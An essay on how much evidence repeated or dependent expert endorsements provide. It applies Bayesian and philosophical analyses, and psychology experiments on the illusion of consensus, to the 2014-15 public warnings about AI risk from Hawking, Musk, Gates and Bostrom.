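The condition is weaker than full conditional independence. If X and Y are conditionally independent, the second bracket equals the ratio Y's opinion would have had if X had never spoken. If they are only partly independent, Y's opinion usually adds some evidence, but less than that. As with the two witnesses to the crash, frequent agreement does not prove dependence, because two people who work separately and are each right five times in six will agree on a true-or-false question about 72 per cent of the time.

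The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows nothing about how two experts are connected may treat them as independent until he has evidence that they are not, which would let him go by the number of experts on each side. Goldman doubted this, because people who work in the same field very often influence one another or share some third influence. He thought that a novice could expect some independence among scientists, who criticise one another's views, but that numbers alone were a poor guide. If creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he would not advise a novice to side with the creationists, because he assumed that the creationists depended more on their leaders. The public record documents several of the connections behind the AI warnings, so Pollock's default would not apply to them even if it were sound.

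### Can a follower add anything?

In *When experts disagree*, David Coady (2007) denied that dependent opinions are always worthless. He argued that Goldman's formal proof relies on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples of the guru and the rumour are unconvincing. A follower has usually chosen whom to follow, and that choice may carry information even if he never thinks about the question.

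Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a guru is equally likely to be good, meaning right five times in six, or useless, meaning right half the time. He answers a yes-or-no question on which you had no opinion, so his answer is about 67 per cent likely to be right. You then learn that he has a follower, a man who follows 80 per cent of good gurus and 20 per cent of useless ones. This raises the probability that the guru is good from 50 to 80 per cent and the probability that his answer is right to about 77 per cent, so the follower's copying has added evidence.

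This example shows that a copier can add evidence, but it still satisfies Goldman's inequality. A guru who has just given a right answer is more likely to be a good one, and the man is more likely to follow a good one. He therefore agrees in 57.5 per cent of the cases where the guru is right and 35 per cent of the cases where the guru is wrong. So the fact that someone copies doesn't show that he is a non-discriminating reflector.

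The follower's choice of guru also counts only once. If the guru answers ten more questions and the follower agrees every time, those agreements add nothing, because you already knew whom he follows. People who had never heard of Bostrom learned from Musk's recommendation of *Superintelligence* that a capable man thought Bostrom worth attention, but anyone who already knew Bostrom's work learned much less. Once people knew that Musk trusted Bostrom on this subject, they could learn little from Musk's agreement with any further claim in the book.

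Coady gives only a qualified defence of siding with the majority. He finds some truth behind Goldman's principle in what economists call information cascades, where each person sees what earlier people chose and sensibly copies them. After the first few choices, the rest add almost no new information.

Jennifer Lackey objected in 2013, as Zach Barnett explains in *Belief Dependence*, that people can depend on a source and still use their own judgement. She calls dependence *autonomous* when a person assesses how reliable the source is, watches for signs of error and compares what he hears with what he already believes, and non-autonomous when he merely parrots the source. Suppose that Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. If he first double-checks her working, or at least satisfies himself that she is good at logic, his agreement seems to support the answer even though he got it from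 her. If he parrots her, his agreement is worthless, but Lackey attributes this to his irrationality, not his dependence. She concludes that we need no general rule against counting dependent opinions among people who are equally rational and well informed.

### Agreement that you could have predicted

Barnett answered Lackey in 2019 with a case in which everyone is rational and nobody copies. Dawn judges the sex of chickens by their head movements, a method that is right 90 per cent of the time. Millions of other people judge by how the chickens strut, which is also right 90 per cent of the time. Everyone always applies their method correctly. A chicken walks past, and Dawn judges it to be female while the millions judge it to be male.

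An onlooker who knows all this should be undecided. One of the two methods has failed on this chicken, and he has no reason to think it was Dawn's. The millions' opinions count as one because they were bound to agree, even if they never met and each discovered the method alone. By Barnett's definition, one opinion depends completely on another if you could have predicted it with certainty from the other in advance. "In advance" means setting aside what the person actually concluded, since otherwise you could predict every opinion you already know about.

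This account explains why Lackey's examples seem to count against the rule. If Chad might have found a mistake in Beth's answer, you could not have been sure he would agree, so his agreement is informative. The same is true if he had not yet decided whether she was good at logic. But if you already know that he has judged her reliable and will therefore copy her, his judgement is evidence and his matching answer adds nothing to it. You would have just as much reason to trust Beth if he had fallen ill and missed the exam.

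The exam can also be used to calculate how much evidence different kinds of agreement add. Suppose you have no opinion on a true-or-false question, so the odds are 1 to 1. Beth is right five times in six, so her answer has a likelihood ratio of 5/6 ÷ 1/6 = 5. After you see her answer, the odds that it is right are 5 to 1, a probability of about 83 per cent. Chad then gives the same answer.

If he copied her blindly, he would have agreed whether she was right or wrong, so the odds stay at 5 to 1. If he checked her answer and had an even chance of catching a mistake, he would certainly have agreed when she was right, but only half the time when she was wrong. His ratio is then 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, and the odds become 10 to 1. If he solved the problem alone and is as reliable as she is, his ratio is 5 and the odds become 25 to 1. That is a probability of 25/26, or about 96 per cent, which is the figure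 Barnett gives for independent agreement.

| How Chad reaches his answer | Chance that he agrees if Beth is right | Chance that he agrees if Beth is wrong | His likelihood ratio | Odds that their answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies blindly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Rolls a die and copies unless it shows a six | 5/6 | 5/6 | 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Checks, catching half of her mistakes | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 10 to 1 |
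| Solves the problem alone | 5/6 | 1/6 | 5 | 25 to 1 |
| Is never wrong when Beth is wrong | 4/5 | 0 | No limit | Certain |

The figure for the check assumes that Chad never rejects a correct answer. If he sometimes did, his approval would be weaker evidence. For example, if he rejected one in five of Beth's correct answers while still catching half her mistakes, his ratio would fall to 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6, and the odds would be 8 to 1.

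The second row of the table shows why Barnett's account requires more than unpredictability. Chad gives the opposite of Beth's answer when the die shows a six, so you cannot predict his answer with certainty, and he is right more often than not. But when he agrees with Beth, you learn only that the die did not show a six. Barnett accepts that whatever makes agreement uncertain must be related to whether the answer is right. Goldman's inequality rules Chad out directly, because he is equally likely to agree with Beth whether she is right or wrong.

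In another of Barnett's examples, Dawn asks three friends who work independently and adopts the majority's answer. Nobody could predict her answer from any one friend's, and she may be more reliable than each of them, but someone who has already heard all three learns nothing from her. Similarly, an endorser who reports the general opinion of his circle may seem independent of Bostrom, Musk and Hawking when compared with each separately, but still add no evidence to what the three provide together.

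The last row describes two people with complementary strengths. Chad is still right five times in six, but he is never wrong on the same question as Beth, so whenever they agree, they are right. Nobody meets that standard in practice, but a weaker version is common, so complete independence is not always the best thing to hope for. A philosopher's view may gain the most support when the person who agrees is likely to notice what philosophers miss.

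Barnett's case "Moved by Argument" is the closest to that of a famous person who endorses a book. Beth thinks of an argument and Chad finds it convincing. How much evidence his agreement adds depends on how likely she was to persuade him if her argument was good, and how likely if it was bad. It adds very little if Beth is so charming that Chad would have been convinced in either case, but it may add a lot if he often resists her, and resists bad arguments more than good ones.

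Some philosophers think that being persuaded by an argument is different from taking a person's word. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Finnur Dellsén treats experts as autonomous if other experts' opinions do not influence them directly, though other experts' arguments may. By that standard, Gates could have learned the whole case from Bostrom and kept his autonomy, provided he made up his own mind about it. Dellsén proves that, other things being equal, agreement among experts is a better guide to the truth when the experts are more autonomous.

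Dellsén's proof depends heavily on the condition "other things being equal". He compares two groups whose members are individually just as likely to accept H, and he assumes that the groups are equally likely to agree on H when it is true. The less autonomous group agrees more often overall, so all its additional agreements must come when H is false, which makes its agreement weaker evidence for H. But experts who influence one another may also agree more often on truths. Dellsén offers a second version of the proof that allows for this, as long as the difference in dependence is large enough to outweigh it. Neither version shows that a person persuaded by an argument would have resisted a bad one, so Barnett's two questions still need answers.

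### When everyone judges the same evidence

Even careful, independent judges cannot learn more from a body of evidence than it contains. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, did not account for this limit in his classic result about majorities. He proved that if each member of a group is more likely than not to be right about a yes-or-no question, and their chances of being right are independent, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If 10,000 such people each have a 51 per cent chance of being right, their majority vote will be right about 98 per cent of the time.

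Franz Dietrich and Christian List thought this implausible for a real jury. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (2004), they imagine that the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Every juror sees the hair and reasons well, but reaches the wrong conclusion. Adding jurors cannot help, because they will all see the same hair.

Condorcet's theorem requires the truth to influence each vote separately, as if each juror had found a fresh clue. In Dietrich and List's model, the truth influences the votes only through the evidence, and once the evidence is fixed, the votes are independent of one another. The model includes an ideal observer who interprets the evidence as well as anyone could. The evidence is *misleading* if this observer would reach the wrong verdict. Whatever the evidence is, each juror has a better than even chance of agreeing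 with the ideal observer.

Dietrich and List prove that, as the jury grows, the probability that the majority agrees with the ideal observer approaches 1, but the probability that the majority is right approaches only the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Even if everyone votes guilty, the probability of guilt approaches only the probability that a defendant is guilty when the evidence, properly read, points to guilt. If that is 90 per cent and a court requires 95, even ten million unanimous jurors could not justify a conviction.

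Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely at first, the evidence points to the truth 90 per cent of the time, and each juror reads it correctly 80 per cent of the time. One juror's guilty vote makes guilt 74 per cent likely. The table shows how this probability changes as more jurors vote guilty, first in Dietrich and List's model and then in a case where each juror has separate evidence of the same quality.

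| Jurors who all vote guilty | Probability of guilt if they share the evidence | Probability of guilt if each has separate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 74% |
| 2 | 85% | 89% |
| 3 | 89% | 96% |
| 5 | 90% | 99% |
| Unlimited | 90% | 100% |

The source argument is the shared evidence for anyone who judges the danger of AI by reading it. Agreement among independent readers can make it more likely that the argument is as strong as it looks, but it can't rule out a premise that seemed reasonable to every careful reader in 2014 and is false for reasons nobody could have found by reading. Early endorsements can still matter despite this limit. In the example, the second and third jurors together raise the probability by 15 points, and all later jurors combined raise it by about 1 point. If each juror were less skilled, it would take more of them to approach the same limit.

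Most experts share some of their evidence but not all of it. Brian Weatherson's *Mixing Expert Opinion* (2021) studies such cases using jars of marbles. An organiser secretly marks one marble from an equal mixture of black and white ones, and puts it in a jar with nine others drawn at random. An expert called Ivy sees seven white marbles in the jar and says there is a 70 per cent probability that the marked one is white. If a second expert, Zack, looks at the same jar and says the same thing, the probability stays at 70 per cent. If the organiser replaces the nine unmarked marbles with a new random draw before Zack looks, and he also sees seven white marbles, the probability rises to about 84 per cent.

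When the organiser replaces only some of the marbles, the answer lies between these two, and Weatherson found that it rises in nearly a straight line with the number replaced. As a rough guide, if half of the two experts' evidence is separate, their agreement at 70 per cent justifies a belief of about 77 per cent. A similar estimate could apply to Musk if his opinion rested half on Bostrom's argument and half on what he had seen as an investor in DeepMind. The share is hard to estimate because Musk never said how much each had influenced him.

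### Followers of an opinion leader

People who defer to the same leader can still be independent of one another in the sense that Condorcet's theorem requires. David Estlund (1994) proved this with an example in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*. A leader is right 80 per cent of the time. Two voters are each right 55 per cent of the time on their own and 60 per cent when they follow him to some extent. They are then both right in 36 per cent of cases, which is 0.6 × 0.6, so whether one is right does not affect the chance that the other is. Deference would also make a majority of many such voters more accurate.

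The voters achieve this only because they choose well when to follow. Estlund imagines someone who votes as the *New York Times* recommends seven times in ten and believes that he knows when to reject its advice. If he is wrong about that and his choices are no better than random, he will be right only 58 per cent of the time when the newspaper is right 70 per cent of the time. For his vote to stay independent of other followers' votes, he would have to be right at least 70 per cent of the time. He would need to recognise some of the newspaper's blind spots, or, as Estlund puts it, to "add some wisdom" of his own.

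Estlund's result gives less support for counting famous endorsers than it seems to, because he doesn't count the leader's own vote. In the AI debate, people have usually heard from the leader, Bostrom, as well as from those who may have followed him. Estlund's figures imply that the leader's opinion alone has an 80 per cent chance of being right. One follower's agreement raises this to 83 per cent. But if both followers agree with him, it drops to 72 per cent, because all three are right together in 26 per cent of cases and wrong together in 10 per cent.

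This odd result comes from how Estlund built the example. When the leader is wrong, the two voters are always either both right or both wrong, so a unanimous mistake is fairly common. Most real followers won't fit this pattern. But the same two votes can be independent of each other and still lower the probability of the leader's claim once you have heard from him. Whether an endorsement adds evidence depends on which other opinions you have already counted.

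### A test for any endorser

To test an endorser, first list the people whose opinions you have already counted, and decide whether he is vouching for H or for S. Then make two estimates, setting aside the fact that he did endorse the claim:

1. If the claim were true, and everyone on your list had said what they said, how likely would he have been to endorse it?
2. If the claim were false, and everyone on your list had still said the same things, how likely would he have been to endorse it?

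Your new odds are your old odds multiplied by the ratio of the first estimate to the second. If you cannot think of anything that would have made him less likely to endorse a false claim, such as separate evidence, a critical reading or a good record of choosing whom to trust, the two estimates should be equal and the odds should not change.

Gates's recommendation of *Superintelligence* at Boao bears on S, the proposition that the source argument works. Suppose you gave S an even chance after hearing from Bostrom and Musk. If you think Gates had a 60 per cent chance of recommending the book if S were true and a 50 per cent chance if it were false, the ratio is 1.2 and your belief in S rises to 55 per cent. If you lower the second figure to 20 per cent, the ratio is 3 and your belief rises to 75 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show that the chance of his recommending the book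 if S were false matters as much as the chance if S were true, though his admirers are more likely to think about the chance if S were true.

The test is harder to apply to people who talk to one another constantly. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, distinguish three reasons sources may agree: they share evidence, they have conferred, or they have similar backgrounds. All three can produce the same pattern of agreement but affect its value as evidence differently. Standard Bayesian tools can handle a few sources, but Pilditch and colleagues argue that these tools cannot represent even a small social network in which the sources also talk among themselves. For a close circle, it may be better to make the two estimates for the group as a whole, of how likely its members were to end up agreeing if the claim was true and how likely if it was false.

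## How audiences count repeated voices

Readers of the AI warnings in 2014 and 2015 may have instinctively given one person's warning less weight once they saw that it repeated another's, though few would have estimated how likely Gates was to agree with a false claim. Psychologists have tested whether people discount repeated claims in this way, mostly with invented news stories and social media posts.

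### The illusion of consensus

*The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports five experiments, each with 240 adults in the United States. In the first, participants read made-up news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. Another group read the same five articles, but the optimistic ones all cited the same expert. A comparison group read only one article on each side. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that the economy would keep improving.

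People who saw one optimistic expert cited four times were 13 points more confident than the comparison group. If they had counted only original sources, they would have treated the four citations like one. Four different experts raised confidence by 15 points, and the 2-point difference was small enough to be chance. Yousif and colleagues call this response to repetition the *illusion of consensus*.

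Participants who made no mistakes when they later picked the cited experts out of a list of ten names showed the same pattern, so inattention does not explain the result. Participants may have trusted journalists to check an expert before quoting him, so the second experiment replaced the articles with student essays about a Swedish tax proposal. Every essay in favour contained the same six facts, so reading four of them gave people no more information than reading one. In the third experiment, participants had to identify the sources before they rated the claim.

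In the fourth, the researchers first asked whether several articles would be more believable if each cited a different source or if all cited the same one. Half the participants chose different sources, a third saw no difference and 16 per cent chose the single source. Those who chose different sources then read the articles, and their ratings did not differ significantly between articles that cited different sources and articles that cited the same one.

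| Experiment | Rise in confidence with several original sources | Rise with one source repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 1. News articles on Japan's economy | 15 points | 13 points |
| 2. Student essays on a Swedish tax | 12 points | 11 points |
| 3. As in 1, but identifying the sources first | 14 points | 11 points |
| 4. As in 1, only people who had called different sources more believable | 20 points | 14 points |
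| 5. News articles on a bear at a school | 23 points | 4 points |

People may well make a small deduction for repetition, so the common summary of this work, that they cannot tell the two kinds of agreement apart, is a little too strong. Several sources scored slightly higher than one repeated source every time, and the fourth experiment's comparison involved only about 80 people, too few to detect a 6-point gap reliably. When the researchers dropped the highest and lowest fifths of the ratings in the third experiment, the repeated source scored lower. But an article that merely passes on an expert's view should add almost nothing to the expert's own word, and the deductions in the first four experiments were much smaller than that would justify.

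### When people do discount

The result was very different in the bear experiment, where participants read that students had or had not seen a bear on a school campus. Four reports based on one student's sighting raised confidence by only 4 points, which was not significant, while four separate sightings raised it by 23. Yousif and colleagues conclude that the illusion is strongest for claims that nobody can check directly. Most people understand how a rumour of a bear spreads better than they understand how four journalists came to quote the same economist.

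Hugo Mercier and Helena Miton also found, in 2019, that people could discount shared sources. In one of their stories, three friends say that a restaurant is not very good. Participants gave the friends' agreement less weight if each friend added that Peter had told them it was disappointing. In other experiments, participants discounted agreement among people who shared a motive, but not among people who merely thought alike. If famous endorsers think alike, audiences may therefore fail to discount their agreement.

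Sulik, Bahrami and Deroy pointed out in *Social influence and informational independence* that mentioning Peter in the restaurant story reveals a shared source but also suggests that the friends have never eaten at the restaurant. Participants may therefore have been discounting hearsay in general.

To separate the two, Sulik and colleagues showed 200 people a cartoon town in which five residents watched television and then predicted the result of an election for mayor. Sometimes the residents watched four different channels, and sometimes four of the five watched the same one. Participants moved their own predictions towards the residents' by about the same amount in both cases.

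That experiment also tested a more generous explanation of the illusion, that people treat the choice of a source as evidence of its quality. If four newspapers quote one economist, a reader might infer that he is the best one available. Sulik and colleagues told some participants that the residents had picked their most trusted channel, and others that the channels were random. This made no difference either, so the participants do not seem to have been reasoning about why people chose their sources.

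Saoirse Connor Desai and her colleagues at the University of New South Wales suspected that people doubted whether the different experts were independent. Nazaroff (2022), in *How can we get better at discerning misinformation from reliable expert consensus?*, describes their experiments for the university. The researchers first reproduced the illusion with articles about a fictional tax policy. They then told some readers of several experts that those experts had used different data and methods. These readers were more convinced than people who read one expert repeatedly.

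The team found the same difference among 200 people who read mock tweets about election polls, once the tweets made clear that the pollsters had worked separately. It appeared again among another 365 people, some of whom saw the polls endorsed by individual tweeters instead of news outlets.

These results suggest that equal ratings can result from two mistakes. People give several experts too little credit, because they suspect them of sharing evidence, and they give a repeated expert too much. Explaining that the experts were independent corrected the first mistake, but participants still did not fully discount the repeated source. Connor Desai suggested that repetition may make a claim feel truer by making it familiar, or that people may assume a source quoted so often must be a good one.

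Simmonds, Ransom and Stephens (2024), in *Navigating Health Claims on Social Media*, describe earlier work in which one health organisation making the same argument five times persuaded people as much as five organisations making it once each. This did not hold for ordinary individuals. Simmonds and colleagues suggest that people expect expert bodies to have seen much the same evidence, in which case a second body would add little even if it had never consulted the first. That reasoning is sensible for the five organisations, but it does not explain why hearing from one of them five times should help.

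### More repetition, and noticing without correcting

Most of these experiments used only three or four voices, while a social media user may see the same claim many times. So Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, showed people up to ten mock posts supporting a claim about genetically modified crops. Participants began with one post on each side, then read three batches of three more supporting posts and rated the claim after each batch. Every post came from a different news outlet, but some participants saw a new expert cited in each post while others saw the same expert cited every time.

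After the first batch, when participants had seen four agreeing posts, confidence had risen by a similar amount in both groups. It then kept rising for those who saw new experts but levelled off for those who saw the same one. This happened both in the first experiment, where 132 people read posts in favour of the crops, and in the second, where 146 people read posts against them. The results were about 7 times more likely if the groups really diverged than if they didn't in the first experiment, and about 38 times more likely in the second.

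So people eventually stop counting a repeated voice as further evidence, at least on a subject where few of them have strong opinions. But they did not discount the repetitions they had already counted, and those who saw the same expert ended up more confident than they had been after the first two posts.

People also differ in how much weight they give to independent agreement. For *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* (2025), Alister and colleagues asked 78 Americans to judge 60 real claims, each shown with mock posts. Almost everyone moved towards the majority. According to Connor Desai and colleagues, only 23 per cent consistently gave more weight to independent agreement, and they accounted for most of the small average effect.

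Even people who recognise that one source depends on another may not correct for it. In *Reasoning about (In)Dependent Evidence*, Strittmatter, Pilditch and Lagnado (2024) gave 80 people a medical case and a criminal case, each with two investigators. In the medical case, the patient had a 10 per cent chance of having a tumour before any doctor examined her. For some participants, a senior doctor who was right 95 per cent of the time reported a tumour, and then a novice who was right 80 per cent of the time agreed. The novice had either read the senior doctor's report or worked without it.

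The senior's report has a likelihood ratio of 19 and the novice's has a ratio of 4. If the novice worked alone, the two reports together raise the probability of a tumour to about 89 per cent. If he copied the senior, the probability stays at the 68 per cent that her report justifies. If he read her report and then examined the patient himself, the probability should usually fall between those figures. Participants correctly said that the second report depended more on the first when the novice had read it, but on average they estimated the probability of a tumour to be no lower than when he had not. Those who saw a very strong dependence treated the second report as more redundant.

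Someone weighing famous endorsements can therefore know that Musk recommended Bostrom's book and still feel as sure as if Musk had reached his view alone. Making the two separate estimates in the test for endorsers can correct for this, which participants in these experiments failed to do.

### What readers of the AI warnings saw

News coverage of Hawking, Musk and Gates probably made the illusion stronger than it was in the experiments. When Yousif and colleagues repeated a source, they printed the expert's name in every article, formatted like a link. The AI coverage gave readers three different famous names, and it often left Bostrom out or mentioned him as the author of a book that one of the three had recommended. This looked like agreement among several original sources.

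Connor Desai found the illusion when people read several sources and nobody explained whether these were independent, which is the closest match to how readers met the AI warnings. Hawking, Musk, Gates and Bostrom were four voices, and at about that number participants in the later experiments had not yet begun to separate repetition from independent agreement. More coverage would not necessarily have helped. Participants' confidence levelled off when they kept seeing the same expert's name, but a reader who keeps seeing three names doesn't have that cue. Readers also could not check the danger of superintelligence, which makes it much more like an economic forecast than a bear on a campus.

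The comparison is limited because the experts in the experiments were invented or little known, and a reader who already admired Hawking might have weighed his word differently. Readers who counted several voices were also not entirely wrong, since Musk's worry and Hawking's sources both predated Bostrom's book.

### From tweets to policy papers

Hugo Neri and Fabio Cozman looked for the effect of such warnings in Twitter data from 2007 to 2018. They used the *social amplification of risk framework*, which Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn, Paul Slovic and colleagues proposed in 1988 to explain why the public sometimes reacts strongly to risks that specialists consider small and barely reacts to risks they consider serious.

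The framework treats news of a hazard as a signal that passes through "stations", such as scientists, journalists, campaigners, officials and friends. Each station can strengthen the signal by repeating or dramatising it, or weaken it by leaving things out. People respond to the version that reaches them. Their responses have secondary effects, such as higher insurance costs, lost trust in institutions or demands for regulation, which may spread well beyond the people the hazard harmed. "Amplification" here need not mean exaggeration, because a station can also strengthen a signal that deserved more attention.

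Studies of this kind often begin with an accident, such as a leak at a nuclear plant, but Neri and Cozman found no comparable disaster behind the fear of AI. The risks people on Twitter associated with AI were mostly existential, and this association became popular after the last quarter of 2014, when Musk made his "summoning the demon" remark and Hawking gave his BBC interview. Neri and Cozman concluded that public statements by experts, a term they use broadly, had driven the perception of risk. They counted new research institutes, new companies and a White House policy initiative among the secondary effects.

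The timing fits their explanation, but 2014 was also the year *Superintelligence* was published, Google bought DeepMind, and *Transcendence* reached cinemas. A count of tweets cannot easily separate the effect of Hawking's words from that of the book, or of growing interest in AI generally.

Twitter data reveal even less about what individuals believed. Someone may share a headline because it is frightening or ridiculous, and people who tweet about AI are not a representative sample of the public. Above all, the data do not record what the same person thought before and after reading a warning, or whether they counted three famous names as three reasons or as one. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), which cites Neri and Cozman on the influence of experts, reports that most people worry more about concrete problems such as losing their jobs. The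 subject that dominates discussion of AI risk on Twitter may therefore not be what people fear most.

In *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019), Vassilis Galanos drew on the sociology of expertise, rather than social amplification, to describe "expanding experts", people with undoubted expertise in one field who speak with authority about another. Galanos compiled a chronology of their press statements about AI from 2014 to 2018 and traced the effect on policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. AI specialists were largely absent from these debates, and Galanos recommended bringing them into policymaking. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos named Hawking and Musk as the prominent examples of expanding experts.

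At least one specialist, Stuart Russell, was among Hawking's co-authors in 2014, though he got little of the credit. Policy documents are better evidence of influence than tweets because officials choose what to put in them. But an official who mentions Hawking may find him convincing, or may only want to show that the government has noticed a public worry.

### Does the messenger change the response?

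Experimenters could answer this more directly by attributing the same warning of catastrophe to different people, such as Hawking and an unknown AI researcher. They could also tell some readers that several famous endorsers had drawn on one book, and see whether those readers lowered their estimates. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 come close to parts of this design.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested messages about AI's effect on the environment on 2,142 Americans. On a scale from -100 to 100, a negative message lowered people's view of that effect by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a journalist. A positive message raised it by about 20 points with either messenger. The messenger made a clear difference to only one of the many attitudes they measured, a preference for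 refrigerators with AI.

In that experiment, the journalist was reporting scientists' findings. Readers were reasonable to treat the two messengers alike, because each reader heard from only one and so could not count the same finding twice. The result suggests that content can matter far more than who delivers it, but the experiment was about energy use, a more familiar subject than superintelligence, and neither messenger was famous.

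The messenger mattered more when people had to decide what to support. Boston College's *Mobilizing action* (2026) describes four studies by Anandita Sabherwal, Gregg Sparkman and colleagues, with about 55,000 participants. Participants chose between policies or products, including AI policies, after learning which groups supported or opposed each one. Support from scientists and ordinary citizens together persuaded them more than support from governments or companies, and still persuaded them when governments and companies were opposed.

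Hawking might therefore carry more weight as a scientist than Musk or Gates do as businessmen. But the participants were responding to whole groups, and a celebrity's reputation may matter more than his profession. The participants were also choosing solutions rather than judging how likely a catastrophe is.

Being a scientist may add less credibility when the subject is AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that people viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. These views did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025. A scientist from outside the field, such as Hawking, might have escaped that suspicion, though the survey did not test this.

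In the closest design to a direct test, a Chinese experiment from April 2026, 635 adults each read a mock social media post about a risk of AI (Zhang, 2026, *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*). The post came from one of six sources: scientists, a government, AI companies, traditional media, popular science commentators or an AI. Participants reported how credible they found it and how much they feared AI. The published description covers the design and data but gives no results, so it does not yet show whether a popular science commentator frightens people more than a scientist does.

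*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey taken at Harvard before and after a talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Audience members said how great they thought the risk was, how confident they were and how much priority it deserved. Unlike a count of tweets, this design can detect a change in people's views after they hear the reasoning. But everyone had chosen to attend and heard the same speaker, so the survey cannot separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the speaker.

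## Estimating whether a famous reader would catch a mistake

An endorser who learned an argument from someone else can still add evidence by checking it, even if he sometimes misses a mistake. How much he adds depends on how much more likely he is to endorse a sound argument than a flawed one.

### A model of a fallible checker

Suppose you know the source argument and give S, the proposition that it works, a probability of 30 per cent. To keep the sums simple, assume that H is certain if S is true. If S is false, H still has a 5 per cent chance, because AI could be dangerous for reasons that Bostrom missed. Then

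P(H) = P(S) + P(not S) × P(H | not S) = 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.335

A famous person now reads the argument and endorses it. If he is a weak checker, who endorses 50 per cent of working arguments and 40 per cent of broken ones, his endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 1.25. It raises the odds of S from 3:7 to 3.75:7 and the probability of H from 33.5 to 38.1 per cent. If he is a strong checker, who is twice as likely to endorse a working argument as a broken one, his endorsement raises the probability of H to 48.8 per cent. All these figures are invented.

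| Endorser | Endorses a working argument | Endorses a broken argument | Likelihood ratio for S | P(S) afterwards | P(H) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 30.0% | 33.5% |
| Does not check | 50% | 50% | 1 | 30.0% | 33.5% |
| Weak checker | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 34.9% | 38.1% |
| Strong checker | 60% | 30% | 2 | 46.2% | 48.8% |

How freely someone gives praise doesn't by itself affect how much their endorsement counts as evidence. A harsh critic who endorses 10 per cent of working arguments and 5 per cent of broken ones has the same ratio of 2 as the strong checker, so his endorsements are equally strong evidence.

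The checker in this model tests S, and he affects H only through S. If he found a fatal flaw and you trusted him completely, the probability of H would fall to 5 per cent and not to zero. His endorsement also means less to someone who fears AI for other reasons. Suppose you thought H had a 30 per cent chance of being true even if the source argument failed. You would start at 51 per cent, and the strong checker would take you to about 62, a rise of 11 points instead of 15. (If he also has evidence of his own about AI, that is a separate reason to listen to him.)

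An endorser's ability only helps if he uses it on the argument. Suppose a brilliant reader endorses 80 per cent of working arguments and 20 per cent of broken ones when he examines them properly, a ratio of 4. When he only skims, he endorses 60 per cent of both kinds. If there is a one in four chance that he examined this argument properly, he would endorse it 65 per cent of the time if it worked and 50 per cent of the time if it didn't. His ratio drops to 1.3, about the same as the weak checker's. If the chance is three in four, the ratio is 2.5. So an estimate of the ratio based on his brilliance alone could be far too high.

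### Which steps could each man check?

To find the mistake in an argument, a reader has to understand the step where it fails. In the source argument, that step could be a forecast about technology, a claim about what goals a machine would have, or a claim about whether its designers could control it.

Suppose a broken argument is equally likely to fail in each of these three areas. A checker finds half the faults in the areas he understands and none elsewhere, and he endorses any argument in which he finds no fault. If he understands only one area, he endorses every working argument and five in six broken ones, so he is 1.2 times as likely to endorse a working argument as a broken one. If he understands two, the ratio is 1.5. He has to understand all three to reach the strong checker's ratio of 2.

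Hawking could judge whether the laws of physics limit how intelligent machines can become, and he argued in an article with Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek that they do not. Theoretical physicists are also used to following a few assumptions to extreme conclusions, which is much of what checking the claims about goals requires. But his work on black holes gave him no experience of how quickly software improves or how companies test their products.

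Musk ran companies that build complicated machines, so he must have known how easily engineers miss faults and how competition makes them rush. His stake in DeepMind gave him some contact with AI research, though an investor sees a laboratory very differently than a researcher does.

Gates probably had the best background for judging the claims about control. In a New York Times interview in August 2026, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, he called coding the subject he knows best. Programmers learn early that a program will follow its instructions even when they are not what the programmer meant, which is a small version of the problem of specifying a goal for a superintelligent machine. Experience with ordinary software does not settle whether that lesson applies to a machine clever enough to understand what its designers meant.

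None of the three was a philosopher or an AI researcher. By this rough estimate, each could check one area fairly well and perhaps part of another, so his ratio would be between 1.2 and 1.5 if he read carefully.

### Does general ability carry over?

That estimate could be too low if a brilliant person can pick up whatever a new subject requires. Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, argued that people should be very slow to assume this. He calls someone an epistemic trespasser if they are competent to judge questions in one field but judge questions in another without that competence. He defines expertise as having both enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. His first example of a trespasser is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Researchers tested the therapies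 and did not find the effects.

A trespasser might defend himself by saying that the other field has no relevant evidence, or that his own field has already settled the question. Neither defence would have been convincing for AI in 2014. He might also say that his skills transfer to the other field, a claim that Ballantyne tested against a century of psychological research.

Skills transfer between similar tasks. In a 1941 experiment, boys fired BB guns at an underwater target, and those who had first learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the target's depth. Skills transfer less reliably when the setting changes more. People who had solved a puzzle presented as a medical problem failed to solve the same puzzle when it was about warfare.

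A study by the educational psychologist Samuel Wineburg is closer to the case of a famous scientist reading Bostrom. He gave historians and secondary-school students contradictory documents about the Battle of Lexington, the first military clash of the American Revolution. Specialists in American history did best, but historians of other places and periods also did better than the students. Some of the outsiders' skill carried over because they knew to ask who had written a document and why.

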